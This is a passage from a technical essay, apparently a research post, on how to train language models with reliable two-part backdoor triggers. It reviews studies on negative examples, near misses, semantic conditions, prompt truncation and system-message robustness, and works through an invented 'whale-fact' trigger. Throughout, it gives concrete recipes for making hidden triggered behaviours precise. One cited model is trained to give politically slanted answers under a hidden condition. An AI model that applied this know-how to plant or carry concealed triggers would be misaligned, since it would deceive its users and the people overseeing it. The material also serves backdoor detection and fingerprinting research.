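| 3% | Two | 100% | 6% |
| 3% | Five | 100% | 2% |

With negatives at 1 per cent, the false activation rate fell from 100 to 17 per cent, but the activation rate on the full trigger fell too. The model still ignored the second condition, "instantly", and had only become less likely to respond to "frankly". A researcher who looked only at the false activation rate might mistake this for success. With negatives at 3 per cent, the model learned the intended rule, and its activation rate on the full trigger did not fall.

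The proportions of the training data explain the fall at 1 per cent reasonably well. Half of the added examples containing "frankly" have the target answer when there are two kinds of negative, but only one in five does when there are five kinds. A model that responds only to "frankly" should therefore give the target answer less often as the kinds of negative increase. The observed rate did fall, although the observed 28 per cent is well below half.

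### The dips at 5 per cent

More data did not always help. The table lists the published success rates of the full trigger on the emotion task, without correction. All rows but the last used five kinds of negative example.

| Model | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 28.1% | 100% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| LLaMA-13B | 70.0% | 89.9% | 100% | 98.2% |
| LLaMA-30B | 50.8% | 96.5% | 50.3% | 100% |
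| LLaMA2-7B | 65.4% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 100% |
| OPT-6.7B | 53.2% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 100% |
| GPT-J-6B | 81.5% | 96.2% | 84.7% | 100% |
| BLOOM-7B | 75.2% | 94.5% | 76.7% | 99.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, no negatives | 99.9% | 100% | 89.7% | 100% |

LLaMA-30B's score fell from 96.53 per cent to 50.27 per cent and then rose to 100 per cent as the dose increased from 3 to 5 to 10 per cent. Huang and colleagues speculate that models at intermediate doses sometimes overlearn the negative examples, so the trigger words begin to suppress the behaviour even when both are present.

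Some of the data fits this explanation. When BLOOM-7B's success rate fell, its false triggered rates also fell, from about 2 to about 1 per cent. But LLaMA-30B's false triggered rates were also below the unpoisoned model's at 10 per cent, when the full trigger worked every time, so low rates don't show that a model is suppressing the behaviour. The last row of the table is a more serious problem, because that model had no negatives to overlearn and its success rate also dropped at 5 per cent. The explanation could still account for part of the larger dips, but not for all of them.

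Differences between training runs are another possible explanation. Each cell in the table probably describes a single trained model, because the study's three repeats are repeats of the evaluation. In the instructions that Huang and colleagues published with their code, the sample training commands run once, on the emotion task with one fixed seed, and only the evaluation commands include the option for three repeats. Sampling error in the test is too small to matter, since a rate near 50 per cent on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

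Six of the eight rows dip at the same dose, which is a little suspicious because independent chance dips would be spread more evenly. If the researchers used the same seed everywhere, every model at 5 per cent may have received the same selection of poisoned examples, and one poor selection could have lowered several results at once. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by retraining GPT-J-6B at 5 per cent with five different seeds, varying both the choice of data and the training. If the dip persisted, overlearning would become more plausible, and the next step would be to repeat the runs with fewer negatives.

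### Whether larger models need more examples

Huang and colleagues also conclude that larger models need more poisoned data, because LLaMA-7B reached satisfactory results at 3 per cent, LLaMA-13B at 5 and LLaMA-30B at 10. This conclusion depends heavily on one low result for LLaMA-30B, 50.27 per cent. If that result came from an unlucky run, the trend mostly disappears, because both larger models did better than LLaMA-7B at 1 per cent, and LLaMA-30B did better than LLaMA-13B at 3 per cent.

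They suggest this is because larger models have more parameters to fine-tune. That explanation doesn't fit the experiment well, because it used QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA, and so trained only a small adapter. Souly and colleagues studied single triggers at several model sizes and found that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow. Two-part triggers could behave differently, but three models with apparently one run per setting aren't enough to establish that they do.

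### Newer models

Newer models learn full triggers easily. In *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which uses triggers for benign purposes such as personalising a model's style, LLaMA3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B responded to the trigger almost every time after training on 10 to 20 triggered examples. These triggers had only one condition. Zhang and Pei report success rates above 94 per cent for every multi-word trigger they tried, but they report no tests of partial triggers.

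Obidov and colleagues tested 75 adapters on five models, including Llama-3-8B and a DeepSeek model. One in five adapters had a composite trigger based on the 2023 method. For two of the three target behaviours, the pooled success rate over all trigger types was 100 per cent on every model, so the composite triggers must have worked every time too. The comparison prompts were clean, so the pooled figures don't show whether one part of the trigger would have been enough.

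Training on negatives has become common. Wen and colleagues used both kinds of partial trigger and sampled more heavily near their length threshold. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) made a text-only and an image-only copy of each example with a two-part trigger, and Haselhorst and colleagues trained on near misses for conditions about meaning. The detailed comparison of different kinds of negative still comes from the 2023 experiments on LLaMA-7B, a model now several generations old. Repeating it on a current model, with several training seeds, would be useful and fairly inexpensive.

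### The trade-off between the two errors

Negatives can reduce false activation in two ways. They can help the model distinguish a partial trigger from a full one, which need not increase missed activations. They can also make the model more reluctant to activate whenever it detects anything like the trigger, and missed activations then increase. LLaMA-7B shows the first effect at 3 per cent and the second at 1 per cent.

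The cost of reluctance is easy to estimate for an idealised model. Suppose the model's ability to distinguish the cases stays fixed, its probabilities match the proportions in its training data, and the researcher multiplies the number of negatives by $k$. The odds of activation on any prompt that resembles the trigger are then divided by $k$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln k$$

The invented whale-fact results were 93 per cent for the full trigger and 31 per cent for A alone. From these results, the formula gives the following rates.

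| Negatives multiplied by | Full trigger | A only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 31% |
| 2 | 87% | 18% |
| 5 | 73% | 8% |

Whether to use five times as many negatives depends on how often people send each kind of prompt. If A-only prompts are 100 times as common as full triggers, the added negatives would prevent about 23 unwanted whale facts for every full trigger, but would also cause 0.2 missed ones. The designer should accept that unless one missed whale fact is worse than about 110 unwanted ones. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common and the two errors are equally bad, the added negatives help only slightly more than they hurt.

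A real model can do better than the formula predicts, because extra negatives usually also help it distinguish triggered inputs from untriggered ones. When Huang and colleagues increased the negatives for GPT-J-6B while holding the triggered examples fixed, false activation fell and the success rate sometimes dropped slightly. Beyond one negative of each kind per triggered example, the results levelled off and fluctuated. Increasing the triggered examples and the negatives together, as in the step from 1 to 3 per cent, reduced both kinds of error. It therefore seems sensible to increase both first, and to change the ratio only when that stops helping.

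### Which examples to add first to the whale-fact model

The original training set had 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 triggered ones, and a model that responded to A alone would fit all of them. A-only examples, in which a Marlow customer asks about rice, tax or travel and gets an ordinary answer, are therefore the most urgent addition. The test results also support this priority, since in the earlier traffic example A-only prompts would produce about 15 unwanted whale facts in 5,000 conversations and B-only prompts about 2.

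The researcher still needs B-only examples, even though B alone rarely causes a misfire at the moment. A-only negatives are consistent with the rule "B alone is enough", and a model that can no longer rely on the company name may switch to that rule. If one ordinary question in 50 is about gardening, the data already contains about 20 B-only examples. The easiest way to get more is to copy the triggered gardening questions, replace Marlow with another company, and let the original model answer them. Each pair then differs only in the company and the whale fact. Accidental clues such as the "Hi there" greeting appear in both versions, so they no longer distinguish the triggered questions from the copies.

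After these come the misplaced conditions:

- **Both in the user's message:** a customer of another company asks whether Marlow's secateurs are any good for roses.
- **Both in the system message:** the operator's instructions describe Marlow as a seller of garden tools, and the customer asks about boiling rice.

These correspond to the arrangements that still misfired 23 and 44 per cent of the time in the word experiments. The whale-fact model may handle them better, because a system message is more clearly separate from a question than an instruction is from the text below it. Testing them first would show whether many examples are needed. The swapped arrangement, in which the system message mentions gardening and the user mentions Marlow, can be left out of training and used to test whether the model has learned the rule.

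To reach 100 examples of each kind, including the 20 gardening questions already there, the researcher adds 380 negatives to the original 1,100 examples. If the full trigger then starts to fail, the results at 1 per cent suggest adding more triggered examples before removing any negatives.

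## Conditions defined by meaning

Suppose a researcher wants a model to show its target behaviour only when the user works from home (condition A) and has slow wifi (condition B). These semantic conditions are harder to teach than two fixed words because neither has a clear boundary. Messages with the same meaning also tend to share other features, such as tone, topic, length and their writers' habits.

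### Where a condition begins and ends

It is unclear whether someone who works from home only on Fridays meets condition A. A connection that drops out every hour isn't exactly slow, and when a user blames the wifi, the cause may be an old laptop. The researcher has to pair each such message with either the target answer or a normal one, and two people labelling the same messages would sometimes disagree.

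A trigger with two conditions gives the labeller and the researcher more chances to disagree. Suppose a labeller recognises each condition in 90 per cent of the messages where the researcher would say it holds, and the misses are independent. The labeller then recognises both conditions in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the intended triggers, and the other 19 per cent enter the training set with normal answers. If the same labeller sorts the test prompts, a model that follows the researcher's rule perfectly will seem to misfire on the triggers the labeller missed.

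Some conditions also come in degrees. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to respond to explicit racism in the user's prompt. The stronger the racism, the more likely the model is to activate, and a mild or passing remark is generally not enough. The experiments with input length had a similarly blurred boundary, but a program could find examples near that threshold by counting tokens, whereas someone has to judge how close each example of racism is.

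Even the line between a fixed string and a semantic condition is not always clear. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, studied triggers defined by meaning. In the comments, Jan Betley gave the example of "pip install torch==2.12.0", a command that installs one version of a software library. It is a fixed string, but it also implies that this version has been released, which had not yet happened at the time. Qin answered that he would call the trigger semantic if the model also accepted the next version number, or versions of other libraries. This test is useful because it depends on how the model responds to new wordings, regardless of what the designer intended.

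By this test, a model can turn a fixed phrase into a semantic condition without anyone intending it. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights on a trigger phrase about ducks. The target behaviour, a general tendency towards harmful answers, appeared 17.5 per cent of the time with the trained phrase and 23.8 per cent with "it quacks like a duck", which was not used in training. Reworded versions of a different trigger, a formatting instruction, produced the behaviour 10.0 to 11.2 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.2 per cent without a trigger.

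Other triggers stay narrow. Haselhorst and colleagues examined a Llama 2 model whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" did not set it off. The difference may be that a phrase about ducks is ordinary English, while a word between bars looks more like a code. But the models and target behaviours also differed, so this is only a guess.

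### A feature that comes with the trigger

The next table shows an invented training set for the wifi model. It has three examples with the full trigger, two with each partial trigger and one ordinary question.

| Message | Works from home | Slow wifi | Frustrated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I work at my kitchen table and every call freezes. I'm losing my mind. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Target |
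| Home office again, and one email takes five minutes to send. I give up. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Target |
| I do my job from my flat and no page ever loads. So fed up. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Target |
| What should I buy for my home office? | Yes | No | No | Normal |
| How do I fit a desk into the spare room I work in? | Yes | No | No | Normal |
| Why is hotel wifi usually slow? | No | Yes | No | Normal |
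| The library's wifi is slow. Can I save a map for later? | No | Yes | No | Normal |
| How long should I boil rice? | No | No | No | Normal |

The researcher followed the advice for fixed words and included negative examples for both conditions. Even so, the rule "the user is frustrated" gets all eight answers right with only one of the two features the intended rule needs.

Three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, and these messages cover only four of them. A rule can assign either yes or no to each of the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the training set, including "works from home and has slow wifi", "is frustrated" and "is frustrated and works from home".

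A model that relies on frustration would miss a calm "I work from home and my wifi is slow. Which router should I buy?" and activate falsely on "My bank wants the quarterly figures by midnight again and I can't take much more". Relying on the "Hi there" greeting causes the same two kinds of error in the whale-fact model.

Every additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Adding length, topic and writing style to the three features above gives 64, and writing examples of each by hand becomes impractical. It is easier to make the unwanted feature equally common in all four cases. If half of the messages in every case are frustrated, frustration no longer helps to predict the answer. A partial correction may not be enough. If 90 per cent of triggered messages and 10 per cent of the others are frustrated, the frustration rule is still right nine times out of ten, and Hermann and colleagues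 found that image networks sometimes rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one.

Published training prompts show how such a feature gets into the data. Qin and colleagues had a language model rewrite ordinary chat requests to include the trigger concept. They told it to avoid obvious words, such as "fruit" when the concept was fruit, so that the trained model would not rely on a single keyword. But the rewriting also changed the style of the requests. Hua posted four random examples from the astrology data, and all four are longer than the originals and contain "cosmic" or "celestial". A 14-word request for a login system grew to 53 words, with mentions of "celestial influences" and "cosmic cycles". A model trained on these prompts alongside ordinary ones could learn to recognise long, ornate requests instead of astrology.

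Two of the models in that project had two-part triggers. The researchers tested each model on 100 triggered and 100 benign prompts that they had kept out of training.

| Condition or conditions | Triggered prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology and prophetic-sounding language | 91% | 0% |

If the model had to recognise each condition separately and sometimes missed one, the two-part triggers would work less often than the single one. They did not, although with 100 prompts a measured rate of 91 per cent is consistent with a true rate between about 84 and 95 per cent. These figures compare full triggers with benign prompts, so they don't show whether the second model's trigger requires snow sports as well as fruit.

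### The stressful finance job

The fixed replies in Qin and colleagues' main models mention the trigger concept, so a commenter asked whether they had trained any behaviour unrelated to its trigger. Hua replied that the closest case was a model meant to give vague self-help advice when the prompt involved working from home and slow wifi. In his example, the model compares the user's situation to a podcast playing at half speed and suggests doing an unpleasant chore as fast as possible for a minute.

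Qin found that complaints about a stressful finance job produced this advice, although they did not use the intended concept. The team mostly discounted the experiment because the training had not gone as planned. Hua gave no rates, so it is unclear how often the finance complaints triggered the advice, or whether complaints about slow wifi ever did.

Nobody has published an explanation, but the invented dataset suggests one. If most of the training prompts about wifi were complaints and most of the ordinary prompts were not, the model may have learned to respond to frustration. It may also have learned something between wifi and frustration, such as stress at work, which covers both the slow connection and the bank.

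Part of the problem could be that a tip for getting through a bad afternoon is a fairly natural reply to someone with a stressful job. The original model may already lean towards such answers, so a little fine-tuning could make them common for anyone under stress. By contrast, the original model would almost never add a whale fact to a reply about gardening, because the two are unrelated.

Five kinds of prompt would distinguish most of these explanations. The table shows which of them should produce the advice under each rule.

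| Prompt | Intended rule | Frustration | Stress at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works from home, slow wifi, calm | Yes | No | No |
| Works from home, slow wifi, frustrated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance job, calm | No | No | No |
| Finance job, frustrated | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cancelled holiday, frustrated | No | Yes | No |

The researcher should also run every prompt through the original model. If it often gives the frustrated finance worker similar advice, part of the apparent false activation was there before fine-tuning.

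### The Bonn models

To test a detection method, Haselhorst and colleagues at the University of Bonn trained four models with semantic conditions. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each training set, 90 per cent of the examples were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, about 5 per cent were full triggers with the target answer, and about 5 per cent were near misses with normal answers. The sets contained between 3,000 and 10,000 examples, so each had roughly 150 to 500 triggers and about as many near misses. They trained each model for one pass through the data.

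One of these models responds when the user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter. It ignores the user's request and replies with one of 30 quotations from Voldemort, the villain of the books. The researchers describe this as a single trigger, but it has two parts, the topic and the attitude. A user who asks why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire" meets only the topic condition, and a user obsessed with another fictional franchise meets only the attitude condition.

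This is the only one of the four for which the paper gives activation rates. Rounded to the nearest per cent, the behaviour appeared in 100 per cent of the cases where it should and 0 per cent of those where it shouldn't, which is as good as any result for two fixed words. The paper does not give the number of test prompts or separate rates for the topic alone and the attitude alone. Earlier in training, the model misfired on a significant fraction of non-trigger prompts. It may have learned a looser rule first and narrowed it later, as the linear example suggested can happen when a condition has a weak signal.

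The trigger of the politically slanted model mentioned earlier is more obviously two-part. The model favours economic redistribution only when a user who claims a federal position asks for a view on policy. In one place, the paper describes the model's views as unremarkable when only one condition holds. Elsewhere it makes the weaker claim that neither condition alone reliably sets off the behaviour, which would still be true if federal employees got a slanted answer one time in ten. Without rates for each condition alone, the model can't serve as evidence that this kind of rule can be learned with high precision.

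The success of the Harry Potter model also needs some qualification. The researchers adjusted the training length for each model until the behaviour was reliably in place, so the result shows what the recipe can achieve with some tuning rather than on the first try. The results come from single training runs. The researchers also did not train a version without near misses, so it is unclear how much the near misses contributed.

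### Topics and people

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) offer a closer comparison between a fixed string and a topic in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They trained two copies of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model to work a fact or comparison about whales into otherwise normal answers. One copy does this when it sees the string «DEPLOY-7», and the other when it is asked any question about classical music. A third copy takes a negative view of Elon Musk when the prompt is about him.

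| Trigger | Triggered prompts | Clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| «DEPLOY-7» | 94% | 0% |
| Classical music | 79% | 2% |
| Elon Musk, under names used in training | 100% | 1% |
| Elon Musk, as "the SpaceX founder" | 97% | 1% |

The amount of triggered data doesn't explain the 15-point gap between the first two rows. The string appeared in 20 per cent of the first model's training instructions, and 500 of the second model's 2,375 examples, or 21 per cent, were about classical music. The topic may be harder to recognise than the string, because the music model was trained on requests about 35 composers and 14 musical concepts, and a new question may mention none of them. But its training set also had 252 near misses about other kinds of music, while the string model's had none, and these may have made it less likely to activate. Each model comes from a single training run, so chance could also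 account for some of the gap. Retraining the music model without the near misses, with several seeds, would help separate these explanations.

The 2 per cent false activation rate on clean prompts is a poor guide to the rate on jazz or pop prompts. Near misses made up about 13 per cent of the music model's normal training examples (252 of 1,875). If the clean test prompts contained the same share of near misses, and every misfire came from one, the false activation rate on near misses would be about 15 per cent.

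The Musk model did best, probably because a person's name is almost a fixed string. The researchers trained it on five names for him, including "the Tesla CEO", and the trigger still worked 97 per cent of the time with "the SpaceX founder", which they had kept for testing. The original model presumably already linked both descriptions to the same man, so fine-tuning only had to attach the behaviour to an existing concept. The original model is less likely to have a concept for "works from home and has slow wifi", and may have to assemble one from the examples.

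### Dates and future events

Time can also be a condition. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite 2024 work by Price, Panickssery and others in which the trigger is a reference to events after the model's training data ended. No list of words can define this condition, because the designer doesn't know what the events will be. The obvious negative examples are past events, but a model may misjudge obscure ones. If it has never read about a local election in 2015, that election may look much like one that happened after its training. Good near misses therefore include little-known past events as well as famous ones.

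*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that a model can behave very differently on tasks from one year and tasks from the next. Training a specially prepared model on 2025 tasks improved its performance on them but left it weak on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks improved its performance on those but not on 2027 tasks.

The researchers deliberately created this failure. In a simpler version, they first trained a model to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob", two characters who behave differently on prompts marked A and prompts marked B. They then rewarded correct answers on A prompts only. The model came to answer as Alice, who answers A prompts well and refuses B prompts. Training on A prompts alone changed the model's behaviour on B prompts because the first stage had linked the two behaviours.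 Similarly, when someone trains a two-part trigger, an association already in the model can determine how it behaves in cases the new examples don't cover. The experiment does not show how often ordinary models contain such associations.

### Near misses and matched pairs

*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) traces the term "near miss" to Patrick Winston's 1970 dissertation on machine learning, in which a program learned about a small world of blocks. A teacher chose examples that differed from the concept being taught in only a few points, so that each one showed which relations were essential.

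When a condition is defined by meaning, it is harder to change that condition alone. If the researcher replaces "my wifi is slow" with "my wifi is fast", the user no longer has a reason to complain, so the tone changes along with condition B. The researcher can keep the tone the same by giving the user something else to complain about.

| Case | Message |
|---|---|
| Both | I work from my spare room and every page takes a minute to load. I'm fed up. What can I do? |
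| A only | I work from my spare room and the neighbours drill all day. I'm fed up. What can I do? |
| B only | I'm on holiday in a cottage and every page takes a minute to load. I'm fed up. What can I do? |
| Neither | I'm on holiday in a cottage and the neighbours drill all day. I'm fed up. What can I do? |

All four users are equally frustrated, and the messages have nearly the same length and style. A rule based only on these shared features has to treat the four alike, so it gets at least one wrong. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the difference between the scores of the first two messages is

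$$f(x_{\text{both}}) - f(x_{A}) = w \cdot (x_{\text{both}} - x_{A})$$

Only the features that differ between the two messages can separate the triggered message from its partner. In this pair, those features are the slow pages and the drilling, so the model could still learn "no drilling" as its second condition. Other sets should therefore use different complaints, including some calm ones.

A near miss can also replace a condition with something close to it. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes tests for an image generator whose trigger is a scene in which a cat chases a butterfly in a yard. Some test prompts leave out one or two of the cat, the chase and the butterfly. Others describe a neighbouring scene, such as a dog chasing the butterfly. For the wifi model, neighbouring cases would include a freelancer in a café with slow wifi and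 someone at home with a poor phone signal. These are likely to be the hardest cases, and they require the researcher to decide what counts as meeting each condition.

Some messages don't contain enough information to decide whether the condition is met. For example, a reader can't tell from "The internet is awful today and I have a deadline" where the user is working. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* proposes a separate state for cases in which an analyst knows which feature matters but not its current value. Researchers could apply this idea by leaving such messages out of the training set and reporting their activation rate separately, so that they count as neither missed nor false activations.

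The evidence that near misses help with semantic conditions is mostly indirect. The Harry Potter and Musk models were trained with near misses and worked well, but neither Haselhorst and colleagues nor Petrowitsch and colleagues report a version trained without them. The best controlled evidence comes from experiments with fixed words, where negative examples greatly reduced false activation. There is little reason to think they would stop helping when the condition is a topic, but many more could be needed.

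### Varied wording and new writers

Matched pairs remove accidental clues within each set of messages, and varied wording stops the model from relying on phrases that many sets share. The researcher can vary the job, the room, the symptoms of slow wifi and the question at the end. Having several people or models write the prompts also helps, with each contributing to all four cases.

If one model does all the rewriting, it should rewrite negative examples too. In the astrology data, it would turn some ordinary requests into equally long and ornate prompts about cooking or sailing, with normal answers. The style would then appear both with and without the trigger, so it would no longer help predict the trigger.

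The answers need the same treatment. Petrowitsch and colleagues used one teacher model to write both the whale answers and the ordinary ones. For the whale answers, they told the teacher to steer towards whales, and they left that instruction out of the training data. They chose a teacher from the same family as the model they were training, so that fine-tuning would add the backdoor and change as little else as possible.

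These precautions can be trusted only after a test on wording the model has not seen. The held-out name for Musk is a good example of such a test because the researchers kept an entire way of referring to the trigger out of training. A random split of the prompts is a weaker test. Haselhorst and colleagues generated their held-out triggers and near misses the same way as their training data, so any quirk of that process would appear in both.

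For the wifi model, the researcher could keep one writer's prompts out of training, then compare the results on those prompts with the results on new prompts from the writers used in training. If the full trigger works 95 per cent of the time with the familiar writers and 60 per cent with the new one, the model has probably learned something about how the familiar writers describe slow wifi. The researcher should make the same comparison for each partial trigger, because a new writer's complaints about a noisy office or a demanding boss may set off the behaviour even if the familiar writers' complaints do not.

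## Why the same trigger works in one prompt and not in another

A Marlow customer might ask when to prune roses in the first message of a chat or after an hour of questions about deliveries, in English or in Polish, and under a system message of two lines or ten pages. Both trigger conditions hold in all of these conversations, but the whale fact may appear in only some of them. Sometimes the model receives both parts of the trigger and still omits the fact. In other cases, the software around the model deletes one part before it reaches the model. The output looks the same in both cases, but only the first is a fault in the model.

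### Triggers that never reach the model

Part of a trigger can be lost when a chat program builds the model's input. The program decides which earlier messages to keep, wraps them in a chat template (the markers that show where the system message and each turn begin), converts the text into tokens, and cuts the result if it exceeds a limit.

In simulations from 2026, a researcher inserted a harmless marker string into conversations and long documents, shortened them in several common ways, and checked whether the string was still among the final tokens. In half of the 916,200 trials, the researcher left the marker out as a control, and the check never found it.

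| How the software shortens the input | Where the marker was | Reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the start | Start | 21% |
| Cuts the start | End | 94% |
| Keeps only recent messages | Start | 33% |
| Keeps only recent messages | Middle | 55% |
| Cuts the end | System message | 97% |

System messages usually come first, so cutting text from the start removed them about as often as other early text. These percentages depend on the simulated limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. Many current models accept far longer inputs, so a short chat would fit without being cut, but an assistant that reads long documents or runs for hours can still reach its limit.

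For the whale-fact model, cutting the start would remove "Marlow" and leave the gardening question. An ordinary answer to this B-only prompt would be correct, but a test that looks only at the original prompt would record a missed activation. Suppose both parts arrive in a share $d$ of the tests, and the model activates at rate $a$ when they do and at rate $f$ when they don't. The measured rate is then

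$$\text{ASR}_{\text{measured}} = d\,a + (1-d)\,f$$

With the invented rates from earlier (93 per cent for the full trigger and 2 per cent for B alone) and a $d$ of 0.21, this comes to 21 per cent. A researcher might add hundreds of triggered examples to repair a model that already works.

Putting the two parts of a trigger in different places makes a loss nearly twice as likely as it is for a single part. If each part survives with probability 0.8, independently of the other, both survive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance of losing at least one rises from 20 to 36 per cent. Out of every 100 cases, exactly one part is lost in 32 and both are lost in 4, so most losses leave a partial trigger.

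The two losses are often related, though. Cutting a prompt from the start removes the earlier part of the trigger first, so both parts survive as often as the earlier part alone. The losses are more likely to be independent when separate steps can remove the two parts, for example when one program summarises old messages and another trims pasted documents.

Testers can address this by saving the final tokens for every test prompt, checking them for both conditions, and reporting the delivery rate separately from the activation rate among delivered triggers. A text search is enough to check for "Marlow" but not for the topic of gardening, because a summary can keep the topic and change every word. The 2026 simulations used an automatic scorer to judge whether a trigger's meaning had survived a summary. On a small set of hand-labelled examples, 88 per cent of the survivals it reported were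 real, and it found 88 per cent of the real ones.

### Place and distance

A trigger's position in the prompt can affect whether it works even when the model receives the whole prompt, as it did in the film-review experiments described earlier. The distance between the trigger's parts can also matter.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues measured this effect by inserting neutral words between "James" and "Bond", as in "James Super Henry Bond". None of these versions appeared in training. The table compares a model trained on "James Bond" alone with two models that also learned other two-word triggers, which were very similar to "James Bond" in one model and less similar in the other.

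| Words in between | "James Bond" alone | With very similar triggers | With less similar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 1 | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 89.8% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 45.1% | 87.2% | 48.7% |
| 20 | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

With three or more words between "James" and "Bond", the first model responded to the pair hardly more often than to "James" alone, which worked 43 per cent of the time. A Qwen model of about the same size showed a similar decline, from 86 to 47 per cent. Altered versions such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" still worked, but less often.

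Training with very similar triggers removed the effect of distance. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a shared representation of the triggers. But single words also became more effective in that model, with "James" alone rising to 71 per cent and "Bond" to 52. Adding these two effects in log-odds to the base rate of 20 per cent predicts about 91 per cent for both words together, slightly more than the model achieved at any distance. Distance may have stopped mattering simply because the model responds to each word separately, which a two-part trigger should avoid.

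The two parts of the whale-fact trigger are never adjacent, and the distance between them grows as the system message and conversation get longer. If every training example has a short system message followed directly by the question, the training data doesn't cover longer distances. Varying the distance in both partial and full triggers should help the model recognize the trigger at different distances while still requiring both parts.

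### System messages and chat templates

The best evidence on system messages comes from model fingerprinting, in which the owner of a model trains it to give a particular answer to a secret prompt. If the owner suspects that a company is running an unlicensed copy, they send the secret prompt to the company's service and check for that answer. The owner doesn't control the company's system message, chat template or sampling settings, so the trigger has to work in contexts the owner has never seen.

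*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early method of training a model to give a fixed answer to a secret prompt. The simplest prompt is a string of random characters followed by the word FINGERPRINT, and the answer is the Japanese word for hedgehog. A second version places the string inside a chat, with a system message and a request to decrypt it. After further fine-tuning on other data, the simple prompts worked 32 to 44 per cent of the time in ten of 11 models when the researchers had updated all the weights. The chat version worked 75 to 100 per cent of the time in 12 fine-tuned models. The chat template may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also stopped training the model to predict the secret string.

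Two later papers found that changing the system message could disable this kind of fingerprint. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) tried seven system messages on a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters. The Instructional Fingerprinting prompts worked well with no system message or with "You are a helpful AI assistant." A message asking for courteous answers cut the probability of the right response to below 4 per cent, and the other messages, such as one asking the model to talk like a pirate, cut it to below 0.01 per cent.

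*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) used three short system messages, one of which only named the company running the service. With that message, it detected the Instructional Fingerprinting response in none of five attempts on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, one of five on a Qwen model with 3 billion, and all five on a Llama model with 8 billion. A company name in the system message is also condition A of the whale-fact trigger, so even this small change can matter a great deal in some models.

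These failures have two likely causes. If every training example has the same system message, or none, the model may learn that context as part of the trigger. An instruction about style can also compete with the target behaviour. For example, if the answer has to begin in pirate speech, it can't begin with the trained response. Training the model to add a whale fact at the end of its answer avoids that conflict, but "Reply in one sentence" would leave no room for the fact.

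Chat templates can also cause problems by moving a condition to a different part of the prompt. Gemma's template has no separate system message and merges the operator's instructions into the user's first turn. "Marlow" and the gardening question would then both be in the user's message, and the previous training plan pairs that arrangement with a normal answer. A length condition also depends on the template, because Wen and colleagues count the template's tokens as part of the input. If a new template is ten tokens longer, questions that were ten tokens too short will meet the condition.

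### Training across varied contexts

Russinovich and colleagues' own method, Chain & Hash, had the same weakness when they trained it without varied system messages. It failed on every model they tested, both with the pirate message and with one that restricted the model to questions about the weather.

Their remedy was to pair each secret question with many different system messages, written by GPT-4, and keep the answer the same. For base models, which haven't yet learned to follow instructions, they used the chat templates of three model families instead. They also added two to five random tokens before and after the question, which made the fingerprint more resistant to later fine-tuning. The loss has two terms:

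$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fp}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term rewards the right answers to the secret questions. The second penalises changes to the model's next-word probabilities on other prompts, including near misses on the same subjects as the secret questions. The weight $\lambda$, set to 1 in these experiments, balances the two.

After this training, secret questions made of random tokens kept a success probability above 99 per cent under all seven test messages. Questions in natural language averaged 82.8 per cent and varied more. Training with six system messages was enough for the random questions, but the natural ones needed more. A random string appears nowhere else, so the model can recognise it regardless of the surrounding text. Ordinary questions are harder to recognise this way, and the parts of the whale-fact trigger are ordinary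 too.

This kind of training can teach a model to disregard system messages in general. Russinovich and colleagues also tested Scalable Fingerprinting, a 2025 method from another group. Enabling its chat-template option raised its success rate under changed system messages from below 10 to about 90 per cent, but the model then no longer reliably followed the system message on ordinary prompts. Chain & Hash seems to do less damage, since scores on an instruction-following test changed by less than 2 per cent in the three chat models. However, the instructions in that test are in the user's prompt, so a model that had stopped following its system message could still score well.

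The recipe has to be changed for the whale-fact model, because a fingerprint should work whatever the system message contains, while the whale fact depends on the company name in that message. The researcher should therefore vary the length, tone and instructions of Marlow's system messages, then vary other companies' messages in the same ways and pair those with normal answers. The company name is then the only part of the system message that helps predict whether the whale fact appears.

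### Task and language

Triggers can carry over to similar tasks. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained theirs on sentiment and toxicity classification, and "James Bond" worked 87 per cent of the time on classification tasks that were not in the training data. All of these tasks ask the model to choose a label, so the result gives little evidence of whether a trigger would carry over from a question to a table or a computer program. Wen and colleagues report success above 99 per cent on three quite different tasks, but they trained a separate model for each, so their result shows only that a model can learn the trigger within each task.

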